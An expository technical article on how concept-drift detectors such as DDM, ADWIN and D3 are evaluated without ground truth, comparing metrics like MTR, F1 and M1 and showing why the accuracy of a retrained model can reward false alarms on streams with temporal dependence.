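# Proxy metrics for evaluating drift detectors and other monitors without ground truth

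## What a drift detector does, and why its alarms are hard to check

A drift detector checks the data reaching a machine-learning model and raises an alarm when the data appear to have changed. A model trained on last year's customers or sensor readings may be wrong about this year's, so an alarm gives its operators a reason to retrain it or look more closely. Drift detectors are one kind of monitor, which is any procedure that checks a system and raises alarms. Other kinds include anomaly detectors and programs that scan a language model's reasoning for signs of trouble.

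Anyone who builds a monitor has to find out whether its alarms are right. A direct metric scores the alarms by comparing them with ground truth, the record of what really happened. For most real data, nobody has this record, so testers use a proxy metric, a score computed from something else. For drift detectors, this is usually the accuracy of a model that retrains at every alarm. How well a proxy metric can replace a direct one depends on what the detector computes and what ground truth is missing.

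### Streams, concepts and kinds of drift

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive one after another, each of which the learner uses once or keeps only for a while. (The restriction is more a habit of the field than a necessity: Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, argue that streaming data does not by itself force single-pass learning or a cap on memory.) Each example has inputs X, say the words of a news article, and a label y, say whether a particular reader finds the article relevant. The concept at time t is the joint distribution pₜ(X, y), the probability of each combination of inputs and label at that moment. Concept drift between times t₀ and t₁, in the definition of Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, means that for some X

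p_t₀(X, y) ≠ p_t₁(X, y).

The joint distribution is the product p(X) · p(y | X), so either factor can change. Real drift is a change in p(y | X), which is how the label depends on the inputs. Virtual drift is a change in p(X) that leaves p(y | X) alone. The survey by Gama and colleagues gives the example of a reader looking for a flat, for whom articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles keep arriving but their labels flip, which is real drift. If the news site instead hires a new editor, the writing style changes but her interests do not. This is virtual drift as defined here, though the survey classes it as "population drift". Terminology in this field is inconsistent, and Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) wrote *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* partly to catalogue the different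 terms used for the same thing.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Abrupt drift, the only kind with a single date, occurs when one concept replaces another at once, as when a plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In incremental drift, the concept passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate for a while before the new one takes over, as when the reader moves on to holiday homes but keeps returning to dwelling houses.

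### Inside a detector

Most detectors that compare distributions work in four stages, which *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) describes in detail. The detector first selects data, typically a reference window of older examples and a window of recent ones. The reference window may stay fixed, grow, or slide behind the recent one. The detector then summarises each window, for instance as a histogram. Next, it computes a distance between the two summaries. Finally, it converts that distance to a scale on which a threshold is meaningful, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

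The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution, shows all four stages on a single numerical input. The detector takes two windows of data. For each window, it computes the curve F(x), the share of values that are at most x. It then finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Finally, it converts the gap to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm if the p-value is small enough.

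Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues introduced D3 in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*. D3 uses a classifier instead of the curves. It labels the older inputs in a sliding window as one class and the newer inputs as another, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the old and new inputs must differ. IBDD, designed for fast and high-dimensional streams, also uses only the inputs.

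Another family of detectors ignores the inputs and follows the errors of a model that is already making predictions. The best-known example is DDM, the Drift Detection Method, from a 2004 paper by Gama, Medas and colleagues, *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i examples it has an error rate pᵢ with standard deviation sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). While the concept holds still, the error rate of a learning model should fall or level off, so DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It issues a warning when

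pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and declares drift when the left side reaches p_min + 3 s_min. The system then trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning. To put numbers on it, suppose the low point came after 1,000 examples with 10% errors. Then s_min is about 0.0095 and the drift line sits just under 0.1285. If the model gets 43 of the next 200 examples wrong, the overall error rate rises to 11.9%, and pᵢ + sᵢ just crosses the line.

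ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, usually works on the same stream of errors. It keeps one window, splits it in two at different points, and declares drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The user does not have to guess a time-scale, because the algorithm recomputes the window's length from the change it finds. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proves bounds on its false positive and false negative rates.

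### What each kind of detector misses

A detector that reads only inputs cannot detect a change confined to p(y | X). For example, it would miss a reversal in the house-buyer's tastes if the mix of articles stayed the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* formally states that, without labels, one can detect virtual drift, or virtual and real drift together, but not real drift alone.

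That 2025 paper is set in a company that used to check for drift with labelled data but can no longer keep up the labelling, so the limit affects exactly the people who would want such a detector. In the *What Changed?* (2026) benchmark, D3 raised no false alarms but missed every pure change of concept. A detector can also make the opposite mistake. Bayram and colleagues point out that inputs can change without hurting the model, in which case an alarm can lead someone to fix a model that works.

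Detectors that follow errors avoid some of this, but they need true labels soon after each prediction, which many applications cannot supply. They also detect a change only through its effect on one particular model. For many important types of model, Hinder and colleagues cite constructed streams whose drift is irrelevant to the boundary the model has learned and so leaves no usable trace in its errors. A rise in errors also does not reveal its cause. *What Changed?* tuned its error-following detectors to stay silent on null streams (streams known to contain no drift). Those that could be tuned that far still raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, and the benchmark counts the implied advice, "retrain", as wrong in that case.

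A monitor can also miss a change because the model repairs itself. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) paired an adaptive random forest with an outside monitor. The forest is an ensemble of decision trees that keeps learning and replaces outdated trees. The monitor adds up excess errors and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. At a middling threshold, it missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, but only 8% of changes of about 33 points. It missed 96% of changes of 50 points, the largest tested, because the forest recovered before the sum could reach the threshold. The same argument should apply to DDM, although Minato and colleagues did not test it there. It does not apply to ADWIN, which compares averages instead of adding up errors.

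### Test-then-train

The errors come from a procedure called test-then-train, or prequential evaluation. When an example arrives, the model predicts its label from the inputs. The true label then arrives, the tester records whether the prediction was right, and only after that does the model learn from the example. Every example thus serves as test data first and training data second. With a loss L(yₖ, ŷₖ) of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the prequential error after i examples is the running average

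P(i) = (1/i) Σₖ₌₁ⁱ L(yₖ, ŷₖ).

Cross-validation, the usual way to test a model on a fixed dataset, is unsuitable here because it assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution. The running average still includes the mistakes the model made when it had just started learning. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, therefore recommend averaging over a sliding window or gradually reducing the weight of older errors. With a fading factor of 0.999 per step, the result is roughly equivalent to an average over the last 1,000 examples.

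All of this measures the classifier. If a detector resets the classifier, the reset affects the score only by changing later predictions. The score doesn't measure whether anything had changed when the alarm went off.

### Why the ground truth is missing

Real data does not record when drift occurred. Gama and colleagues faced this problem in the paper that introduced DDM. Besides artificial data with planted changes, they used 45,312 records from the New South Wales electricity market, covering May 1996 to December 1998. The market expanded during that time and prices responded to weather and season, so drift is plausible. But the paper states that nobody knows when drift occurs in these data, or whether it occurs at all. On these records, they scored DDM by the error rate of the decision tree it produced, which is a proxy metric.

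Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that more careful record-keeping would not fix this, because what a detector finds depends on which stretches of data it compares. Ideally, a detector would compare the distribution at time i with the distribution at time j. In practice, it has a window of examples from i to j, cuts it at some point k, and compares the two pieces. Choosing the right k requires knowing the distributions that the detector is meant to estimate.

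Their example is a single number drawn from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with standard deviation 1 and a mean that climbs as i/10. Between time 0 and time 100 the mean goes from 0 to 10, so the two distributions of interest lie ten standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. If one treats the climb as a straight line, it is easy to work out what the two pieces look like for different cuts:

| Cut at k | Earlier piece: mean (standard deviation) | Later piece: mean (standard deviation) |
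|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 (1.04) | 5.5 (2.78) |
| 50 | 2.5 (1.76) | 7.5 (1.76) |
| 90 | 4.5 (2.78) | 9.5 (1.04) |
| True endpoints | 0 (1) | 10 (1) |

An early cut represents the start well and the end badly, and a late cut does the reverse. Cutting at the midpoint, a common choice in practice, blurs both. Wherever the cut falls, the means of the two pieces differ by 5, while the true difference is 10. A shorter window makes the measured difference smaller. Over 10 time steps, the same rate of climb produces a difference of only 0.5, which a detector with few examples could easily miss. Because the mean is always moving, no particular moment is the right time for an alarm.

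Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude from this that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector is in effect a yes/no classifier, but nobody has the correct answers to check it against, and an alarm shows at best that the chosen pieces of data look different. They add that improved accuracy after an alarm cannot replace those answers, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a successful detection. Their experiments also support the conclusion, since models that ignore drift often match or beat models with detectors. They say that the current purpose of drift detection is misplaced, but they do not call detection pointless.

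It seems too strong to call the question of whether a stream drifts "ill-posed". Hinder and colleagues define drift as a property of the process that generates the data. A process drifts if two randomly chosen times have a positive probability of having different distributions. This definition doesn't depend on a window, so the question has an answer even if nobody knows it. They acknowledge that a badly placed split between windows can average a drift away, but cite theoretical work that puts the chance of choosing such a split at essentially zero. That result holds for unlimited data, though. They also say that 100 examples may be enough for one stream and 10,000 too few for another. A tester with a finite window therefore still has the problem in the table.

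Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, are more optimistic about testing. They attribute much of the confusion to details testers leave unstated, starting with the model whose errors the detector monitors, which they call the observer. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM ranked first of three detectors when a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) supplied the errors, and last when a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive) supplied them. They therefore fix both the observer and the rules for crediting alarms. The first alarm within a set delay after a known drift is a true detection, further alarms within that delay are repeats and carry no penalty, and any other alarm is false.

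Once those choices are made, two laboratories can score the same detector and get the same result. But the rules require annotated drift dates. If a mean keeps rising, someone would have to decide when the drift begins and how late an alarm can come and still count, and the score would partly reflect that decision. The objection that evaluation is ill-posed therefore no longer applies to benchmarks with known drifts, but it still applies to the electricity data. Iovine and colleagues themselves call detector evaluation an open problem.

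### Three questions about an alarm

They also hold that a detector should respond only when a model's errors rise. Hinder and colleagues, who care about leaks in water networks and failing sensors, want a detector to respond to any change in the data. Some of the disagreement over evaluation is about which of the following questions a test should be designed to answer.

- **Did the distribution change?** This is a question about the process behind the data, whatever model happens to be running. Answering it takes drift dates, or a stream built so that the tester knows them.
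- **Did the model get worse?** This takes labels, and the answer belongs to one model. A shift that ruins a fixed decision tree may cost an adaptive forest a few dozen bad predictions.
- **Was acting on the alarm worthwhile?** This takes a comparison with what would have happened without the action, or with the same action at some other time, and it depends on what retraining costs.

The answers can easily differ. The news site's new editor changes the distribution but may not cause the classifier to make any more mistakes. If an alarm comes after a forest has already recovered, the change was real and did hurt the model, but there is nothing useful left to do. A reset after a false alarm can also raise accuracy, because the newest examples happen to resemble the next few more closely than the old ones do. A tester who looks only at accuracy will then credit the detector with finding a drift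 that never happened.

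## Scoring alarms when the drift times are known

When a tester knows when the drifts happened, scoring a detector means comparing the alarm times with the drift times. Proxy metrics stand in for this comparison, which takes some judgment. Suppose a stream of 10,000 examples has abrupt drifts at 3,000 and 7,000, and a detector raises alarms at 1,000, 3,200, 5,000 and 7,900. The alarm at 1,000 is false, and the one at 3,200 looks like a prompt detection. Whether the alarm at 7,900 detects the drift at 7,000 depends on how late an alarm can come and still be useful, which the tester can't determine from the drift times alone.

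### Missed drifts, delays and false alarms

The missed detection rate (MDR) is the share of drifts that the detector fails to flag. The mean time to detection (MTD) is the average number of examples between a drift and the alarm that detects it, leaving out missed drifts. The mean time between false alarms (MTFA) is the average number of examples from one false alarm to the next. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *CD-MOA*, combined the three into the mean time ratio,

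MTR = (MTFA / MTD) × (1 − MDR),

where higher is better. Under their rules, the first alarm after a drift is a true detection however late it comes, and every other alarm is false. On the made-up stream, the alarms at 3,200 and 7,900 are then true, with delays of 200 and 900, so MTD is 550 and MDR is 0. The false alarms at 1,000 and 5,000 lie 4,000 apart, which gives an MTR of 4,000/550, or about 7.3. (Bifet and colleagues took MTFA from a separate stream without drift. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, computes it from the same alarms as the other metrics, as here.)

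Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, explain that testers need to combine such metrics because a detector can avoid missing any drift by firing at every example, or avoid false alarms by never firing. Some real detectors do fire almost constantly. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams. EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors, detected 95% of the drifts with an average delay of 15 examples, but the share of its alarms that were correct rounded to 0.00%. On streams with no drift, it raised about 63,000 alarms on average.

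A combined score has to weigh false alarms against delays, and few users would deliberately choose the weighting that MTR gives. In one experiment, Bifet and colleagues simulated a classifier that was wrong 20% of the time for 10,000 examples, after which its error probability rose by 0.0001 per example. ADWIN took 1,063 examples to detect the change, and its false alarms were 5.3 million examples apart. A detector based on an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) took only 226 examples, but its false alarms were 375 apart. Their MTRs were about 5,003 and 2. Ranking all six detectors in the experiment by MTR gives the same order as ranking them by MTFA alone. The gaps between false alarms differed by a factor of 14,000 and the delays by only a factor of 11, so the delays hardly affected the ranking. EWMA's false alarms were frequent because Bifet and colleagues had set it to raise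 one about every 400 examples.

Missing drifts can even raise a detector's MTR. When the change came after only 1,000 examples, ADWIN detected it in 13% of runs and had an MTR of 6,150, compared with 5,003 when it detected every change. MTD covers only detected drifts, and ADWIN flagged those after 111 examples on average. The shorter delay more than offset the misses. Haug et al. add that neither MTFA nor MTD is normalised, so MTR can differ greatly between datasets for reasons unrelated to the detector.

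### Distances between drifts and alarms

A tester can avoid deciding which alarm belongs to which drift by measuring only how close they are. Komorniczak describes three such metrics, for all of which 0 is best:

- D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift.
- D2 is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm.
- R is a ratio of the number of drifts to the number of alarms, adjusted so that equal numbers score 0. The simplest such adjustment is |drifts/alarms − 1|.

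On the made-up stream, the four alarms lie 2,000, 200, 2,000 and 900 examples from the nearest drift, so D1 is 1,275. D2 is the average of 200 and 900, or 550. R is |2/4 − 1| = 0.5.

These metrics need no window, but they have odd properties. An alarm ten examples before a drift gets a nearly perfect D2, although no detector can detect a change that has not started. D1 hardly separates a selective detector from a useless one. A detector that fired at all 10,000 examples would have a D1 of about 1,300, barely worse than 1,275, and a D2 of 0. Only R would show the problem, and with this formula R never exceeds 1 when there are too many alarms, but has no upper limit when there are too few.

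One metric also cannot simply replace another. Komorniczak generated random drift times and alarm times at 20 levels of frequency and compared eight direct metrics across 20,000 such pairs. The correlations between metrics peaked at about 0.5 in absolute value. Real detectors might produce stronger correlations, since their alarms are not random.

### Acceptance windows

Most alternatives to distance set a deadline. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, whose benchmark plants known drifts in real data, accept any alarm in the window

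[d_s − δ_pre, d_e + δ_max].

Here d_s and d_e are the start and end of the drift, and δ_max is the longest acceptable delay. The term δ_pre allows for early alarms, because an outside event may affect the data before the drift formally begins. For drifts that the tester planted, δ_pre should be zero.

An alarm inside a window is a true positive (TP), and an alarm outside every window is a false positive (FP). A drift with no alarm in its window is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of alarms that are right, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the share of drifts found, TP/(TP + FN). The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

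F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. Cerqueira and colleagues also divide the average delay by δ_max to get the normalised detection time. Without a deadline, as they point out, a detector can have a perfect F1 with a delay that nobody would tolerate.

They use values of δ_max from 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset. On the made-up stream, with repeated alarms ignored, the same four alarms give these scores:

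| | Window of 500 | Window of 1,000 | Window of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts detected | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| False alarms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| MTD | 200 | 550 | 550 |
| Normalised detection time | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| MTFA | 3,450 | 4,000 | undefined |
| MTR | 8.6 | 7.3 | undefined |

Shortening the window from 1,000 to 500 makes the alarm at 7,900 too late, so it counts as a false alarm and the drift at 7,000 counts as missed. F1 halves, but MTR rises. Only the short delay remains in the average, and the lower average delay outweighs both the missed drift and the more frequent false alarms. ADWIN's MTR rose for the same reason.

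With a window of 2,500, the alarm at 5,000 becomes a repeated alarm for the drift at 3,000. That leaves only one false alarm, so MTR is undefined because there is no gap between false alarms to measure. MTR is also undefined for a detector that catches every drift and never raises a false alarm. Both Komorniczak and Iovine et al. note that the metric needs at least two false alarms.

With so few false alarms, even the method of averaging changes the score. If the tester divides the length of the stream by the number of false alarms instead of averaging the gaps, MTFA is 3,333 for the window of 500 and 5,000 for the window of 1,000. MTR is then 8.3 for the shorter window and 9.1 for the longer one, so shortening the window now lowers the score.

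F1 avoids these problems, but it also builds in a judgment about how much missed drifts matter relative to false alarms. ADWIN had the best F1 in Aguiar and Cano's comparison, at 12.2%, although it detected only 34.5% of the drifts. The Page–Hinkley test, which adds up excess errors, detected 72.2% of them and had the second-best F1, at 9.7%. Its precision was 5.2%, against 7.4% for ADWIN. If false alarms do little harm and missed drifts do a lot, Page–Hinkley seems the better choice.

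### Repeated alarms and slow drifts

Suppose the detector on the made-up stream also fires at 3,250, 3,300 and 3,350, shortly after detecting the first drift, and the window stays at 1,000. Haug et al. use a formula for the false discovery rate that counts every alarm inside a window as correct, so precision rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Under the rules of Bifet and colleagues, the extra alarms are false, so MTR falls from 7.3 to 1.8. Iovine and colleagues ignore repeats, so their scores don't change.

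*Detecting Concept Drift in the Presence of Sparsity* (2022) warns that repeated alarms can inflate a score, so it adds the number of true positives per drift, which is ideally 1. Because two alarms for one drift and none for another also average 1, the paper counts how many drifts the detector found as well. Cerqueira and colleagues use a similar measure, which they call episode recall. If four alarms fall in one drift's window and none in another's, ordinary recall is 4/5, but episode recall is 1/2.

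When a drift is gradual, the evaluator must also decide how to account for its width. *Detecting Concept Drift in the Presence of Sparsity* sets the acceptance interval at four times the width of the drift. Cerqueira and colleagues start the permitted delay at the end of the drift, so any alarm during the transition counts as a detection, but they measure detection time from the start of the drift. The gradual drifts in their benchmark are as wide as δ_max, so an alarm at the deadline would have a normalised detection time of 2, although they describe 1 as the maximum.

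*Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) evaluates a detector that reports a gradual drift as an interval, and counts the report as correct if the interval contains the midpoint of the true drift. If the midpoint is at record 1,000, an interval from 800 to 1,300 is a hit and one from 1,200 to 1,500 is a miss, even if the second overlaps much of the true drift. The paper found no existing definition of mean delay for gradual drifts and measured delay up to the point where the detector identified the drift's end.

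### Why true negatives are missing

Gower-Winter and colleagues note that papers report accuracy and confusion matrices for drift detectors because a detector is in effect a yes/no classifier. A confusion matrix needs true negatives, the occasions when nothing changed and the detector raised no alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues consider true negatives ill-defined because a continuing stream has an unlimited number of moments without drift.

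In the made-up stream, with windows of 1,000, about 8,000 examples lie outside any window, and the detector fires on two of them. It is therefore correctly silent 99.98% of the time if each example counts as an occasion, but 75% of the time (six blocks out of eight) if each block of 1,000 does. Nothing about the stream makes one unit the right choice, and almost any detector looks excellent when the units are small.

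Aguiar and Cano define true negatives. On their streams without drift, the average number per detector ranges from 0 to 0.46, while false positives range from 2.7 to about 63,000. They seem to have counted each whole stream without alarms as one true negative and each alarm as one false positive, which would make any ratio of the two meaningless. Precision, recall and F1 don't use true negatives, which is a good reason to prefer them here.

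### The learner behind the errors

All of these metrics score a given set of alarms, but a detector that monitors a model's errors raises different alarms for different models. The table below gives the figures for the comparison in which DDM went from first to last when Iovine and colleagues changed the model. The stream, SINE Gradual, has sine-shaped class boundaries that change gradually. CUSUM is another detector that accumulates excess errors, and the Hoeffding adaptive tree is a Hoeffding tree that can replace its outdated branches.

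| Model supplying the errors | Detector | MTFA | MTD | MDR | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 0.7 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
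| | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 0.3 | 22.9 |
| | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 0.8 | 14.4 |

(The MTR values differ slightly from what the other columns give, by no more than the rounding of MDR can explain.)

The ranking does change with the model, but partly because of MTR itself. DDM missed fewer drifts with the Hoeffding tree than with naive Bayes and found them almost four times as fast, yet its MTR fell from 29.6 to 1.1 because its false alarms became far more frequent. For all three models, the ranking by MTR again matches the ranking by MTFA. With the adaptive tree, DDM missed 80% of the drifts, but its MTR was still twice that of ADWIN, which missed 30% and was only slightly slower.

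Iovine and colleagues propose to replace both the metric and the model. Their true detection rate is the share of drifts detected, and their false alarm rate is the share of alarms that are false, leaving out repeats. They divide MTD by the longest permitted delay, as Cerqueira and colleagues do. The combined score is

M₁ = true detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − normalised MTD),

with M₁ set to 0 if the detector finds no drift. (The name "false alarm rate" needs care. Bifet and colleagues use it for 1/MTFA, and Cerqueira and colleagues for the number of false alarms per unit of stream.)

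M₁ lies between 0 and 1 and is defined even when there are no false alarms. On the made-up stream, it rises from 0.075 with a window of 500 to 0.225 with a window of 1,000, and F1 rises too. With a window of 2,500, M₁ reaches 0.52. The same four alarms score about seven times as high with the longest window as with the shortest, so two M₁ values are comparable only if they use the same window. Repeated alarms don't affect M₁, although each one could trigger another round of retraining.

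To supply the errors, Iovine and colleagues built a deliberately simple classifier called Sliding Heatmap. It divides the input space into a grid and counts the classes of the last W examples in each cell. It predicts the most common class in the cell where a new example falls. If that cell is empty, it uses the neighbouring cells, and if those are empty too, it guesses at random with a fixed seed to make the guess reproducible. After an abrupt drift, W new examples replace all the old ones in memory, so they set the permitted delay to W.

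They ran ten detectors with nine settings of this classifier on 16 datasets, some artificial and others from INSECTS, a collection of sensor recordings of flying insects with known drifts. Detectors generally scored worse on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones, and none was best on every metric. ADWIN ranked highest for finding drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. DDM's scores also varied more than most across classifier settings, but this variation is hard to interpret because changing W changes the deadline as well as the errors.

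Every detector ran with its default parameters, which Iovine and colleagues say probably made some of them perform worse. Two of the ten, OPTWIN and the EWMA detector, missed so many drifts that they had to be left out of some statistical comparisons. Operators also can't learn from tests on a standard classifier how a detector will behave with their own model. Iovine and colleagues accept this limitation and want to reintroduce the choice of model as a separate factor once the detectors are better understood.

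Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of classifier matters. Cerqueira and colleagues compared detectors across five classifiers on one dataset and concluded that the ranking largely held. Two of the strongest detectors, SEED and STEPD, were in the top five with every classifier. Page–Hinkley, however, had an F1 of 0.00 with an adaptive random forest and 0.78, joint second best, with a boosted ensemble called OzaBoost. A tester who used only the forest would have rejected a detector that works well with OzaBoost.

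## Scoring a detector by the accuracy of the model it retrains

The scores in the previous section all require drift dates, which real streams don't have. Testers therefore often use downstream accuracy, the accuracy of a classifier that is retrained from scratch whenever the detector raises an alarm.

### The procedure and its appeal

The tester chooses a recorded stream and a classifier, connects the detector, and runs test-then-train. At each alarm, the system discards the classifier and trains a new one, either from scratch or from a short buffer of recent examples. The detector's score is the share of correct predictions over the whole stream. The tester then repeats the run for other detectors with the same stream and classifier, and ranks them by score.

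*Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) describes measuring the retrained model's accuracy as a common way to show the benefits of a new detector. Komorniczak finds the practice still in frequent use nine years later and suggests that it may come from early detectors such as DDM and ADWIN, which already tracked a classifier's errors.

The procedure also has advantages, since it works on any labelled stream and measures something users want. A detector that finds every drift is no use to someone forecasting electricity prices if the resets don't improve the forecasts. Downstream accuracy almost directly measures whether acting on an alarm was worthwhile, though it doesn't account for the resources used for retraining.

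The retrained model's accuracy is a much worse measure of whether the distribution changed. Cerqueira and colleagues object that it mixes up the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt, and gives no information about when the alarms occur. A more basic problem is that resetting the model after a false alarm can raise its accuracy.

### A stream without drift on which resets help

Suppose a stream has two labels, A and B, and inputs that are pure noise. Each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.85 and otherwise switches. These probabilities never change, and both labels are equally common in the long run. The stream has no drift of any kind, but it has strong temporal dependence, meaning that each label tends to resemble the ones just before it.

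If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the correlation between two labels k steps apart is

(0.85 − 0.15)ᵏ = 0.7ᵏ,

and the probability that they match is (1 + 0.7ᵏ)/2. Neighbouring labels match 85% of the time, labels five steps apart 58% of the time, and labels ten steps apart only 51% of the time. For predicting the next label, anything older than about ten steps is nearly worthless.

Now take a learner that predicts whichever label has been more common since its last reset. Its accuracy depends on how much it remembers:

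| Labels since the last reset | Accuracy of the next prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 76.1% |
| 5 | 70.6% |
| 101 | about 54% |
| The whole history of a very long stream | close to 50% |

If the detector fires after every example, the learner remembers only the last label and scores 85%, the best possible on this stream. If the detector correctly stays silent, the learner's accuracy falls towards 50%. Downstream accuracy therefore ranks the worst possible detector above a perfect one. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) proves more generally that, when labels tend to repeat, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches that of repeating the last label as the training sample shrinks to a single example.

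Real classifiers also use the inputs, but many contain something like this vote. Naive Bayes, for instance, multiplies the estimated share of each label by the probability of the inputs given that label. Just after a reset, it estimates those shares from a few recent labels, so it favours whichever label is current.

That lean is often an improvement. Žliobaitė and colleagues work out how a classifier should combine the inputs with the previous label. If the previous label is related to the inputs only through the current label, then

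P(yₜ | Xₜ, yₜ₋₁) ∝ P(yₜ | Xₜ) × P(yₜ | yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ).

On the made-up stream, the last factor is 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 for a repeated label and 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 for a switch. If the inputs did carry information and favoured B by 80 to 20 just after an A, the weights would be 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34 for A and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for B, so A would still be the better prediction. A classifier that looks only at the inputs would predict B, and frequent resets partly make up for its ignoring the previous label.

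Temporal dependence can also make detectors fire more often. Detectors such as DDM and ADWIN rely on a classifier's errors being independent of each other. Žliobaitė and colleagues show that this independence generally fails when the labels depend on each other, except in special cases such as a classifier that errs equally often on both labels. Bunched errors in a small sample can then look like a change. They report that the effect is small in practice once a test uses 50 or more observations, but any false alarms it causes may well raise the detector's score.

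### The electricity data

The made-up stream closely resembles the electricity data on which Gama and colleagues tested DDM. The label there records whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours, so it seldom flips from one half-hour to the next. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, give the figures. The commoner label makes up 58% of the records and follows itself 87% of the time, and the other follows itself 83% of the time. Repeating the last label is therefore right in

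0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 ≈ 85%

of cases, without a look at the inputs. The correlation between neighbouring labels is 0.87 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.7, the same as in the example. It doesn't simply die away at longer distances, though, because demand follows a daily cycle and the correlation peaks again every 48 records.

Bifet and colleagues collected 16 published results on these data, and only six beat the 85.3% accuracy of repeating the last label. They also state that, with two classes, repeating the last label beats always predicting the more common one if the rarer label follows itself more than half the time. In a dataset of ozone levels around Houston, 3% of days have high ozone, and only 11% of those are followed by another high-ozone day. Repeating the last label is therefore less accurate (94%) than always predicting a normal day (97%).

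Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, had already connected this to drift detection. She took a learner that ignores the inputs and predicts the majority label since its last reset, and paired it with a detector that fires at random, with a fixed probability after each example. The learner's accuracy was 58% with no alarms and 85% with an alarm after every example, and in between it rose with the number of alarms.

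For comparison, she says that with independent labels the score would be 51% at any alarm rate. That is wrong at the lowest rate, where a learner that never resets would settle on the more common label and score 58%. The correction helps her argument, because it means needless resets would lower accuracy by up to seven points on independent labels, while they raise it by 27 on the real ones.

Random resets may still help because the electricity market really does change, which would make forgetting old data useful even at random moments. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this on three versions each of two datasets, Electricity and Forest Covertype. The first version was the original. In the second, they kept the sequence of labels but shuffled the inputs among examples with the same label, which removes any drift in how inputs and labels go together but preserves the temporal dependence. In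 the third, they shuffled everything, which removes both.

They ran naive Bayes with no detector, with DDM, and with DDM's test replaced by a random one. On the original data and on the version with only the labels in order, accuracy rose as random alarms became more frequent, and random alarms clearly beat DDM. On the fully shuffled data, random alarms lowered accuracy, because each one threw away useful training examples. This is strong evidence that the gain comes largely from the order of the labels. (The middle version isn't entirely free of drift. Keeping the label sequence also keeps any slow change in how common each label is, and Bifet and colleagues show such a change in the electricity data.)

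Researchers still use these data. *AIBL* (2026), which proposes a learner that predicts from stored examples, uses the electricity stream as one test of online prediction. It chooses the learner's settings on 5,000 early records, which it excludes from the test. It reports no recovery times after supposed drifts because the stream has no drift markers. This is a reasonable use of the data because the paper draws no conclusions about detection from it.

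### Replacing the detector with a timer or with chance

A direct way to test whether a detector improves the retrained model's accuracy is to replace it with something that can't detect anything. Bifet did this with a "non-change detector", which ignores the data and has the system build a new classifier after every fixed number of examples. According to Komorniczak's summary, this classified better than any of the detectors in the study. Bifet attributes the result to temporal dependence and recommends against evaluating drift detectors using classifiers alone.

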